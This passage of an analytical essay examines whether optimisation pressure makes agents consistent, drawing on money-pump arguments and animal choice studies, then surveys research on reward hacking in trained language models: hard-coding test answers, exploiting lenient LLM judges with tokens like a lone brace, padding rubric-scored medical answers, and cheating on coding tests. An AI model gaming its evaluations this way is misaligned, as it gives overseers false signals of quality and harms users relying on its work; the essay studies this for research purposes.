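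Carlsmith tentatively argues the other way. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and the other for love of the work, and he expects the second to be better at it. An agent with many habits and preferences tied directly to its task might likewise earn more reward than one that has to work out each time how the task serves a further goal. He calls this speculative, and it applies most clearly to agents with distant goals, since an agent that pursues its score needs little reasoning to connect that goal to the task.

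A claim that an agent chooses rationally about costs doesn't depend on who is right, because a habit and a pursuit of reward can produce the same frequencies. The resulting behavior differs when the source of reward changes. Suppose an experimenter tells the repair agent that the grader will now deduct 0.25 for every check. An agent that pursues its score should stop checking at once, whereas one with a trained habit should continue until further training changes its policy. But an agent that stops might only be treating the announcement as an instruction to save checks. To rule this out, the experimenter could add that the user would still like every repair checked, so that following the instruction would lower the score.

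## Whether stronger optimisation makes choices more consistent

Training makes behaviour that lowers reward less likely, so it should reduce inconsistency wherever inconsistency lowers reward. Some AI safety researchers have claimed more broadly that any agent under enough pressure to succeed will end up choosing consistently. Their main argument is the money pump, in which a trader exploits an agent's inconsistent preferences to guarantee that the agent loses money.

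### The argument from sure loss

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 coin to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and collects the fee each time. The agent prefers what it gets to what it gives up in every swap, but after three trades it has A again and 7 coins, and after nine it has A and 1 coin.

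The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system able to modify itself would have reason to remove such conflicts from its preferences, because they waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued more generally in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent which never throws away something it wants will behave as if it had a consistent utility function. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the pressure to avoid waste comes from evolution, training or the agent itself.

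The argument depends on the agent losing coins, because circular preferences aren't obviously a logical mistake. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes how the philosopher Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which we could hardly use to measure anything if it ran in circles. Paul Anand replied that the best team in a league may usually beat the second-best but lose to a lower-ranked team that happens to match up well against it, and nobody thinks such results are illogical. Unlike the league, though, the agent with 10 coins pays a fee each time it goes around the circle.

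An agent that sees all three trades coming might refuse the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest recent defence of this kind of reasoning, has a pump for agents with foresight. In a version of it, the trader announces three steps in advance:

1. The agent may pay 1 to keep A, which ends the trading.
2. If it declined, it may take B for free, which also ends the trading.
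3. If it declined again, it chooses between C and A, both free.

The agent reasons backwards from the last step. At the third step it would take C, which it prefers to A. If it declined B at the second step, it would end up with C, so it would take B. If it declined to pay at the first step, it would end up with B, and it would rather have A, even with one coin less. So it pays the fee, although it could have kept A for free by declining twice and then choosing A. Foresight doesn't help unless the agent can also commit to a choice it will not want to make when the time comes.

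Neither pump shows how strongly training would discourage the cycle. If completing the cycle once lowers reward by 0.03, then under the penalised-optimum formula the rate at which an agent completes it falls from 50 per cent to only 43 per cent at β = 0.1, and to 18 per cent at β = 0.02. If nobody offers the trade that completes the cycle during training, training has no loss to correct.

### Preferences over whole histories

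Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its consistency if its preferences can be about everything that happens, not just the final outcome. In that case, even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly, because a utility function can assign the highest utility to whatever the robot does, as the trivial reward function does in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

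A utility function of this kind also makes the agent with 10 coins consistent. Someone who pays for three rides on a merry-go-round ends up where he started with less money, but we don't call him irrational, because he wanted the rides. Perhaps the agent wanted the trades. As with Sen's dinner guest, an observer has to decide what counts as a loss before calling the result one.

Shah's objection defeats the inference from "this agent avoids sure losses" to "this agent has goals in the world", but it is weaker against the claim that training removes cycles. In training, the designers determine what counts as a loss by fixing the reward before the agent acts. If the reward is the number of coins left at the end, laps around a cycle reduce it, however much the agent might be said to enjoy them. But training then pushes the agent towards getting more coins, and it removes inconsistency only where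 inconsistency loses coins.

### Agents without a complete ranking

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step. Yudkowsky and others had written as if mathematicians had proved that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose an option worse than another available to it. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and argued that none of them proves this. The theorems show that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions, but not what will happen to an agent that violates those conditions.

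His main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Suppose A and B are such a pair. If the agent regarded them as equally good, adding a coin to A would make it prefer A, but this agent still has no preference between them when a coin is added to A or removed from it. It does prefer A to A minus a coin. A trader could offer it B in exchange for A, then A minus a coin in exchange for B. The agent has no objection to either swap, and if it accepts both, it ends up a coin poorer.

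Thornley pointed out that an agent can prevent this with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A minus a coin. The agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences, and it still has no complete ranking of the options.

Gustafsson's arguments rely on the principle that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on what it can still reach from there, which rules out such a policy. By this principle, an agent holding B should treat the offer of A minus a coin the same way whether or not it used to hold A. The principle has some appeal, since past options are gone, but an agent with incomplete preferences has a good reason to reject it, because remembering what it turned down keeps it from losing a coin. Remembering is also easy for language-model agents, since the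 text they work from normally includes a record of their earlier steps.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell gave what I think is a better reply, which doesn't depend on forgetting the past. Suppose an agent judges its repairs by speed and reliability and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. Half the time, someone offers it 3 points of speed for 1 of reliability. The other half, they offer 3 points of reliability for 1 of speed. The agent refuses every offer and gains nothing. If it had committed to accepting them all, it would have gained 1 point of each on average. Its refusals therefore leave it worse off in expectation by both its own standards, and it would have reason to adopt a fixed exchange rate between speed and reliability.

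Ordinary training imposes an exchange rate between goals without the agent having to adopt one. Reward is a single number, so a programmer who rewards both speed and reliability has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Gaps in the agent's ranking of options can remain only where training never made it trade one goal off against another, or did so too rarely to matter.

### Hummingbirds and a third flower

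Natural selection has been optimising animals for far longer than anyone has trained neural networks, and a small bird can die if it wastes energy. If optimisation pressure alone made choices consistent, animals should choose consistently. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, tested this with three kinds of artificial flower, each holding an average of 30 microlitres of sucrose solution. One kind always held the same amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. When offered only two kinds, the birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others. When offered all three, they preferred the slightly variable flower to the constant one.

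Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) add in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* that Hurly had tested four birds in both conditions, and that all four chose the slightly variable flower more often when the third kind was there. No random utility model allows this, just as none allows an agent to pick A more often once C is available.

Bateson and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 16 birds chose between flowers that differed in volume and sweetness. The sweet flower held 15 microlitres of 40 per cent sucrose, the full flower held 45 microlitres at 30 per cent, and the poor flower held 10 microlitres at 35 per cent. The poor flower was therefore worse than the sweet one in both respects, but sweeter than the full one. When people are given an extra option like the poor flower, they tend to shift their preference towards the option that beats it in both respects, so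 the researchers expected the birds to shift towards the sweet flower. Instead, the birds as a group shifted towards the full one. They ranked the flowers in the same order throughout, but seven of them chose one of the two original flowers more often after the poor one was added.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, proposed that the birds were hungrier. The sweet flower yielded 81.9 joules a second, the full one 92.0 and the poor one 59.5. A bird that divided its visits equally between the first two would average about 87. If a fifth of its visits then went to the poor flower, its average would drop to about 81, ignoring differences in how long each visit took. A hungrier bird has more to gain from the flower with the highest yield, and the birds did shift towards that flower.

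The researchers tested the idea on starlings, which chose between a larger reward after a long delay and a smaller one after a short delay. In training, the birds also met a third, poorer option, which came in two versions, one supplying more food overall than the other. The birds' preferences between the original two options differed with the version, but only when the version changed how much they had eaten. When the researchers evened out the birds' intake with extra food, they could no longer detect a difference. In a separate experiment with no third option, they changed the birds' preferences by varying the extra food alone.

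With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest direct effect of the third option. The result from varying the food alone is firmer, and it shows that an observer who ignores hunger will record inconsistencies that aren't there. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every case. Berg and Gigerenzer report that Kacelnik and his co-authors also applied the explanation to the hummingbirds' changing attitude to risk. I find the explanation harder to accept for Hurly and Oseen's flowers. All three gave the same amount on average, so adding one would have made a bird's intake more variable but not lower.

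### When the best policy runs in circles

A perfect maximiser would sometimes make inconsistent choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that the strategy that maximises an animal's fitness can lead it to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. An option's value to the animal depends on what else is available, because an option it doesn't take now may still be there later, as insurance against a run of bad luck. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour ‘irrational’ behaviour*, found the same for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain, when an option may soon disappear or a better one may turn up.

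The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates the idea with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The example gives a full cycle with these invented numbers. The developer has six months. House A takes three months and earns 12, house B takes six months and earns 10, and house C takes three months and earns 8. Somebody else will buy C within a few weeks, while A and B will stay on the market.

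| Houses for sale | Best plan | Total profit | First purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A only | 12 | A |
| B and C | B only | 10 | B |
| A and C | C, then A | 20 | C |

In her first purchases, the developer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Yet she makes as much money as possible every time, and if she followed a fixed ranking of the three houses, she would earn less in at least one of these situations. A trader could not drain her money through a cycle of trades either. If she could buy only one house and nothing afterwards, she would rank them A, B, C by profit. Her first purchases form a cycle because buying C now lets her buy A later, a possibility missing from a record that lists only the house she bought.

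Berg and Gigerenzer describe a shopper with a long catalogue and little time who compares only the first and last items and takes the better one. Rearranging the pages can make him choose B when A was available, and then A when B was available. If reading the whole catalogue would take more time than a better choice is worth, he has no reason to change his method for the sake of consistency. An agent penalised for computing time during training could learn a similar habit, and more training would then strengthen it.

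### Situations that the pressure never reached

As with Friedman's firms, selection tests an animal's rules only in situations that have occurred. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that rules that do equally well where they evolved may perform very differently in a new environment, such as a laboratory.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found a rule of this sort in starlings. Given two options, the birds strongly preferred the one less likely to lead to food if choosing it showed them at once whether food was coming, even though they could not use the information and got less food as a result. Outside the laboratory, such information is usually useful. A predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else.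 Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated that the preference would have maximised the birds' gains if they could have used the information.

The same species can be consistent in one kind of choice and not in another. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that these worms, which have only about 300 nerve cells, choose between foods as if maximising utility, as tested by GARP. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that the worms' preferences among three odours form a cycle at particular doses, which the researchers had chosen by searching for doses that would produce a cycle. Worms in the soil may seldom meet that combination, in which case natural selection would have had little chance to remove the cycle.

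But novelty can't explain everything. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report the first evidence that an option that is present but unavailable can influence the choices of free-ranging animals in their natural surroundings. They suspect the animals rely on mental shortcuts that usually work well.

The money-pump argument therefore applies much more narrowly to a trained agent. Training discourages an inconsistency if it appears during training, reduces reward, and isn't part of the best available policy. An agent that has repaired functions a million times may have a very stable rate of exchange between its own time and the chance of a bug, but no such rate between money and privacy.

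### Forecasters that became harder to exploit

Current language models have exploitable inconsistencies. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed money pumps from language models' cyclic preferences and Dutch books from their stated probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is bound to lose money. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability that a bill will pass and 50 per cent that it won't. The forecaster should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the bill passes and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it fails, a total of 1.20 for two tickets that will together return exactly 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from such bets exactly when it obeys the laws of probability.

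*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by how much somebody could improve its score without knowing anything about the events. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70 per cent chance of passing and a 50 per cent chance of failing, changing these to 60 and 40 per cent lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.02, whether or not the bill passes. A forecaster is more exploitable when this guaranteed improvement is larger.

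The best evidence that training can reduce inconsistency comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 50,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Its reward included a version of the Brier score: 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On the news questions, it also got 1 for a right answer. Although nothing in the reward compared one forecast with another, the trained model did 44 per cent better on the measure of exploitability and 19 per cent better on a second, statistical measure of consistency, both tested on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028.

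The form of the reward makes this less surprising. If an answer is right with probability p, the average Brier score is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²,

which is highest when q = p. A model that always stated the true probabilities would automatically give figures for "passes" and "fails" that add up to 1. Training it to be right about each question separately therefore pushes it towards consistency among them all.

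When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for right answers, the probabilities it stated (q) did not affect its reward, so training did nothing to keep them accurate. They became so poor that the model's Brier score fell below zero, the score for always stating a probability of 0. When the reward was the Brier score alone, unlikely guesses earned very little. A guess with probability p of being right earns p² on average at the best q, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance earns just 0.01, and the model answered "Unknown" in about 40 per cent of cases. With the extra point for a right answer, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent.

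Training directly for consistency may not generalise so well. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass one check, such as whether the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The adjusted forecasts did better on that check, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. The researchers adjusted finished forecasts rather than training the model, so their result doesn't rule out that training on many checks at once would do more.

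All of this concerns beliefs, but a forecaster with consistent probabilities could still have inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The evidence on preferences mostly compares one model with another. It includes the better fit that Mazeika and colleagues reported in larger models, and a study by Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), cited by Andrews, in which later generations departed less from rational choice. But later models differ from earlier ones in size, data and training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from stronger optimisation.

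### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked the related question of whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They usually gave each model the same task at least 30 times, then divided its error into bias, the error of its average response, and variance, the scatter of its responses around that average. They measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

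If a coding agent passes a test with probability p, and each attempt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total, which is p. On a single test, then, an agent that fails one time in ten counts as more incoherent than one that fails nine times in ten. The measure is more informative across several tests. An agent that always fails the same five of ten tests has an incoherence of 0, while an agent that fails each of the ten half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, though both pass five tests on average.

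Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Variance made up more of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks are usually harder, the researchers also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them by length of reasoning for each science question and by number of actions for each software repair. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although both halves succeeded about equally often, so success rates can't fully explain the pattern. The comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result.

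When the experimenters told models to reason more, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If the two start out equal, averaging four answers reduces variance's share of the error from 50 to 20 per cent. An agent can't average its attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

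As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. The remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If a small model has a bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each, the large model has half the variance, but its incoherence is 50 per cent rather than 25.

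Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they aimed at the right point much more accurately, but their wandering around it shrank more slowly. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily. These models learned by copying examples rather than from reward, so the result is evidence about model size rather than the strength of optimisation.

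Random error and inconsistent preference can occur separately. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time has no variance in its choices, but a trader could exploit its circular preferences indefinitely. An agent with one fixed ranking may still choose differently from one occasion to the next because of noise. Varied answers can also come from a steady aim. An agent that only wanted to finish quickly might answer every hard multiple-choice question at random, and its errors would look incoherent though its aim never changed. So although Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures on complex tasks will tend not to reflect any stable goal, their data support only the weaker claim that the outcomes of those failures will vary.

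They also chose tasks on which they thought the training objective was about right. They expect the opposite result when designers reward the wrong thing, because training reduces a model's scatter and its distance from the objective it was given, but not the distance between that objective and what the designers wanted. An agent that had learned to always hard-code the test answers would fail on an eleventh list in much the same way on each attempt, so nearly all of its error would be bias.

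## When a shortcut is the cheaper way to the same reward

An agent that hard-codes the test answers on every attempt may still be choosing rationally, because any agent that maximised reward minus work would do the same. On this account, it weighs benefit against work no worse than an honest agent does, and its only error is in what it counts as a benefit.

The account is attractive because it explains both honest work and cheating with one rule, that the agent takes whichever route has the greater net benefit. It also predicts that the agent will stop hard-coding once an honest repair has the greater net benefit, which tests could show to be false. Economists had also explained, long before language models, why sensible people behave this way when their pay depends on an incomplete measure.

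### Several tasks and one measure

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. It covers cases where an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills in the test. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating, which is close to what the agent with the sorting function does.

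In their model, a worker doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and can divide them freely between tasks. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless to her without care. If she pays a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task and will divide his hours as she asks. If she adds any bonus for punctuality, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends them all on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the builder would respond strongly to one.

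This remedy doesn't work in training. If every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt beats the average and the agent learns nothing. To improve the agent, designers have to reward something they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is for an employer to restrict activities that compete with the important task. Designers can do the same by stopping an agent from reading or editing its tests.

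Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among several qualities of its output. Each quality improves with effort, but by less and less, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be what a quality is worth to the designers, r the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation and not the designers' aims. The agent then acts as if each quality had the weight

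λ × r + (1 − λ) × w if the evaluation measures it, and

(1 − λ) × w if it does not.

Suppose the repair agent's code has two equally valuable qualities, passing the tests and working on inputs outside the tests, and the evaluation measures only the first. The budget is 10, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, w and r are 1, and λ is one half. Passing the tests then has a weight of 1 and working elsewhere a weight of ½, so the agent maximises

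√e₁ + ½√e₂, with e₁ + e₂ = 10.

At the agent's best split, moving a little effort either way gains nothing, which requires 1/(2√e₁) = 1/(4√e₂). So e₁ is four times e₂, and the agent spends 8 on the tests and 2 on everything else. The designers would have preferred 5 and 5. Compared with that split, the measured quality rises from 2.24 to 2.83, the unmeasured one falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and their total falls from 4.47 to 4.24. A designer who looked only at the test results would see a 26 per cent improvement.

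### What the model proves and what it assumes

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less than the ideal amount of effort into every unmeasured quality, as long as it puts some effort into all of them, and that its output is therefore worth less than it could be. These conclusions follow from the model and don't depend on the square root or the particular weights. The loss shrinks if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful thought about a function might.

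They also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less weight than it deserves, but this does not hold in the example when r is 0.9. The agent still spends 7.8 on the tests, well above 5, because the unmeasured quality has even less weight.

They also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents gain tools. Tools interact in pairs, so the number of qualities that matter grows with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation budgets seldom grow that fast. The measured share of the qualities then falls towards zero, but the loss need not grow. Suppose the evaluation measures one quality out of a larger number, all equally valuable:

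| Number of qualities | Value lost if half the weight follows the score | Value lost if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90% |

The loss is smaller in the middle column because the agent treats the other 99 qualities evenly and overweighting a single one hardly matters. The distortion caused by an incomplete evaluation therefore depends heavily on λ, which is an input to the model. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

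All these results, even the sound ones, apply to a real agent only if it divides its effort as if it were maximising one fixed weighted sum. This assumption goes beyond Wang and Huang's axioms, which they present as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. The relevant axiom requires only that effort respond to the evaluation. An agent could meet that requirement by always putting most of its effort into whichever measured quality its instructions list first. Reordering the list would then change how it divides its effort, which no fixed weights could explain. Wang and Huang say that an agent violates their assumption when it ignores evaluation altogether, but they overlook agents that respond to it erratically.

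Wang and Huang defend the assumption with Friedman's "as if" argument and suggest testing it with GARP. But passing that test wouldn't show that the agent's utility function has one part for the score and another for the designers' aims. The model shows what cost-benefit choice would lead to, but it isn't evidence that shortcut taking is cost-benefit choice, because that is one of its assumptions. Wang and Huang also conjecture that very capable agents would spend effort on making the evaluation itself less accurate.

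### The price at which a shortcut wins

Hard-coding and repairing are alternatives, so an agent can't blend them as it blends effort on two qualities. The formula for the penalised optimum applies more directly. Suppose an honest repair passes 60 per cent of the time and training charges 0.20 for the work, so it is worth 0.40 on average. Hard-coding passes 90 per cent of the time and costs 0.05, so it is worth 0.85. If the agent hard-codes 2 per cent of the time before training, training multiplies the odds of hard-coding by the exponential of 0.45/β:

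| β | Hard-coding after training | With an extra charge of 0.20 for hard-coding | With an extra charge of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 75% | 2% |

The three agents in the first column face the same costs and benefits, and differ only in how strongly training held them to their starting policy. An observer who saw only their behaviour might still call one honest and another a habitual cheat. The extra charge of 0.20 hardly changes the first agent, but it makes the second prefer honest repairs. The third still hard-codes three times out of four, because hard-coding is still worth more. When the charge reaches 0.45, the two routes are worth the same, so training doesn't change the agents' behaviour and each keeps hard-coding at its starting rate of 2 per cent.

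An agent that hard-coded one time in a million at the start would end up doing so only 0.8 per cent of the time, even at the lowest β in the table.

### Training with easier and harder shortcuts

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model trained on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answers. Some prompts stated the answer directly, and others gave a calculation of one, two or three steps that produced it, such as 3×3+3 for 12. With direct answers, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each added step of arithmetic slowed learning, but the reward ended close to 1 in every version.

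A harder shortcut therefore took longer to learn, but the model probably came to rely on it just as fully. This result is consistent with cost-benefit choice but is only weak evidence for it. Even a three-step sum is far less work than a hard mathematics problem, so a maximiser would use every one of these hints, but so would an agent that slowly acquired a habit of using them. A hint that took more work than the problem itself could have distinguished between the two explanations. Training also didn't penalise the extra arithmetic. The harder shortcuts probably took longer to learn because the model got the longer sums right less often, so trying them earned a reward less often.

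In another version, only about a quarter of the problems came with a hint, and the model learned to use the hints when it had them. A single policy can thus adjust its use of shortcuts to what is available. In a third version, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. Models could have written "−1" and stopped, but in the mathematics task they kept reasoning about the problem and put a minus sign in front of the final answer.

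The clearest evidence that training responds to the relative rewards for easy and hard work comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which used rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points. A second model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the usual reward is the sum of their points. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may get the same points as a reminder to drink water, although the first takes clinical reasoning and the second takes almost none. The easy criteria therefore give more reward for the effort. The researchers note that this argument is about the objective and doesn't prove what the optimiser will find.

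They therefore measured the incentive before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each edit gained or lost, first with the criteria scored separately and then with the same criteria in groups that counted only if an answer met all of them:

| Edit to the answer | Criteria scored separately | Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups |
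|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so only the 7.3-point effect is clearly larger than that. If these effects are additive, an answer that dropped its key advice but named one more item would gain about 6 points.

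Training moved the model in that direction. With the criteria scored separately, its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria written by physicians, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model scored these tests, but the untrained model's medical answers were also preferred in two other comparisons without a rubric, in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs.

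The researchers then changed how they rewarded the criteria while keeping the wording the same. The score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0 with all-or-nothing groups, and at 36.7 with one overall score for the whole list. Both changes also raised the score on the ordinary rubrics. Halving the maximum answer length brought the physicians' score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. This comes close to an experiment on prices, because the reward for isolated easy criteria fell and behaviour shifted away from them. However, most of the loss remained, and the explanation fits some subjects less well than others. In creative writing, the usual sum of points raised the score on the held-out measure by 16 points, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

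In these experiments, a route was "cheap" if the model could reliably get the reward by taking it, regardless of the effort involved. The medical model wrote four times as much as before, and the mathematics models kept producing reasoning they no longer needed. Training did not penalize length, so the models had no incentive to save effort. An observer who assumed they maximize reward minus work would therefore mispredict their behavior, and would do better to consider reward alone.

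### Shortcuts that the agent never tries

Training doesn't search through the possible actions for the one with the highest reward. The agent learns only from its own attempts, so being easier can't make a shortcut more likely until the agent has tried it. The shortcut may still become more likely for other reasons, for example because training strengthens similar behaviour, and the agent may then stumble on it.

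If an agent would hard-code one time in a million, 76,800 attempts give only about a 7 per cent chance that it does so at least once. The penalised-optimum formula still predicts some hard-coding at the end of training, because it assumes that training reaches the optimum. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point about correct answers, some of which are so improbable that they are very unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples.

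Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much learning a shortcut depends on trying it. They trained a small model on mathematics with another language model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges of this kind are known to accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model wrote an answer like these by itself in only 19 of 174,760 cases. In three control runs of 76,800 attempts each, it never learned to exploit the judge, although the judge was highly vulnerable.

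The researchers then taught the model 14 such patterns by mixing them into its earlier training examples at different rates. They predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which they define as how often the model produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

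In four further runs, the model had learned only two patterns, and the judge accepted the more familiar one less often. In two of these runs, the acceptance rates were 61 per cent for the more familiar pattern and 90 per cent for the other. An agent that knew both rates would have chosen the second, but the model first came to favour the pattern it already produced more often. In three of the four runs, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate later became dominant. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing that pattern by then, so it kept using the one accepted less often.

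How often honest attempts succeeded also mattered. With the patterns mixed in, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. Training compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an accepted trick has a large advantage when honest attempts usually fail and little when they usually succeed. An agent that weighed costs and benefits would also exploit more on hard problems. However, these results come from one small model, and in the main runs the researchers had replaced about a quarter of its training examples with tricks. A much smaller share may be enough. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment in which a model can make a wrong answer to an arithmetic puzzle pass its test, for the finding that cheating resurfaced in later training when cheating examples made up about 1 per cent of the earlier data.

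A model may start using shortcuts that earn the same reward at very different times. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added the same bonus of 0.5 to a model's reward for one of several irrelevant features. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for praising itself at step 478. It never exploited a bonus for adding blessings, perhaps because it so rarely wrote any. The format was also harder to produce than the other features, and the model's use of it grew more slowly after discovery. When the researchers simply asked for each feature, the model produced the format 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

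When cheating takes over also depends on features of training that change neither costs nor benefits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and noted when a model first cheated in half of its attempts. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with the same settings. Models that cheated more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. Rearranging the same tasks could nearly double the length of training before cheating took over.

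Training can favour a shortcut that earns less reward than the honest route if the agent rarely completes the honest route to begin with. Suppose a job has two steps. Doing both properly earns 1, cutting corners on both earns 0.3, and mixing the two earns nothing. If the agent does each step properly 10 per cent of the time and cuts corners otherwise, doing the first step properly earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 on average, while cutting corners on it earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The same is true of the second step, so training strengthens corner-cutting at both, and the agent ends up earning 0.3. If it had started at 30 per cent, the averages would have been 0.30 and 0.21, and training would have led it to do the job properly. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reward training can get stuck in this way when the starting model too rarely picks the right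 task at each step. An agent trained this way takes a shortcut that a cost-benefit chooser would reject, even if reward were the only benefit.

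## Whether agents' shortcut taking responds to costs

Training experiments show how agents become likely to take shortcuts. After training, an agent's policy is fixed, so an experimenter can raise the cost of a shortcut and count how often the same agent takes it. Researchers have recently come close to doing this by changing the instructions, the difficulty of the task or the stated chance of getting caught. Their results are relevant to three explanations of why a trained model cheats.

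### Costs, cues and misunderstandings

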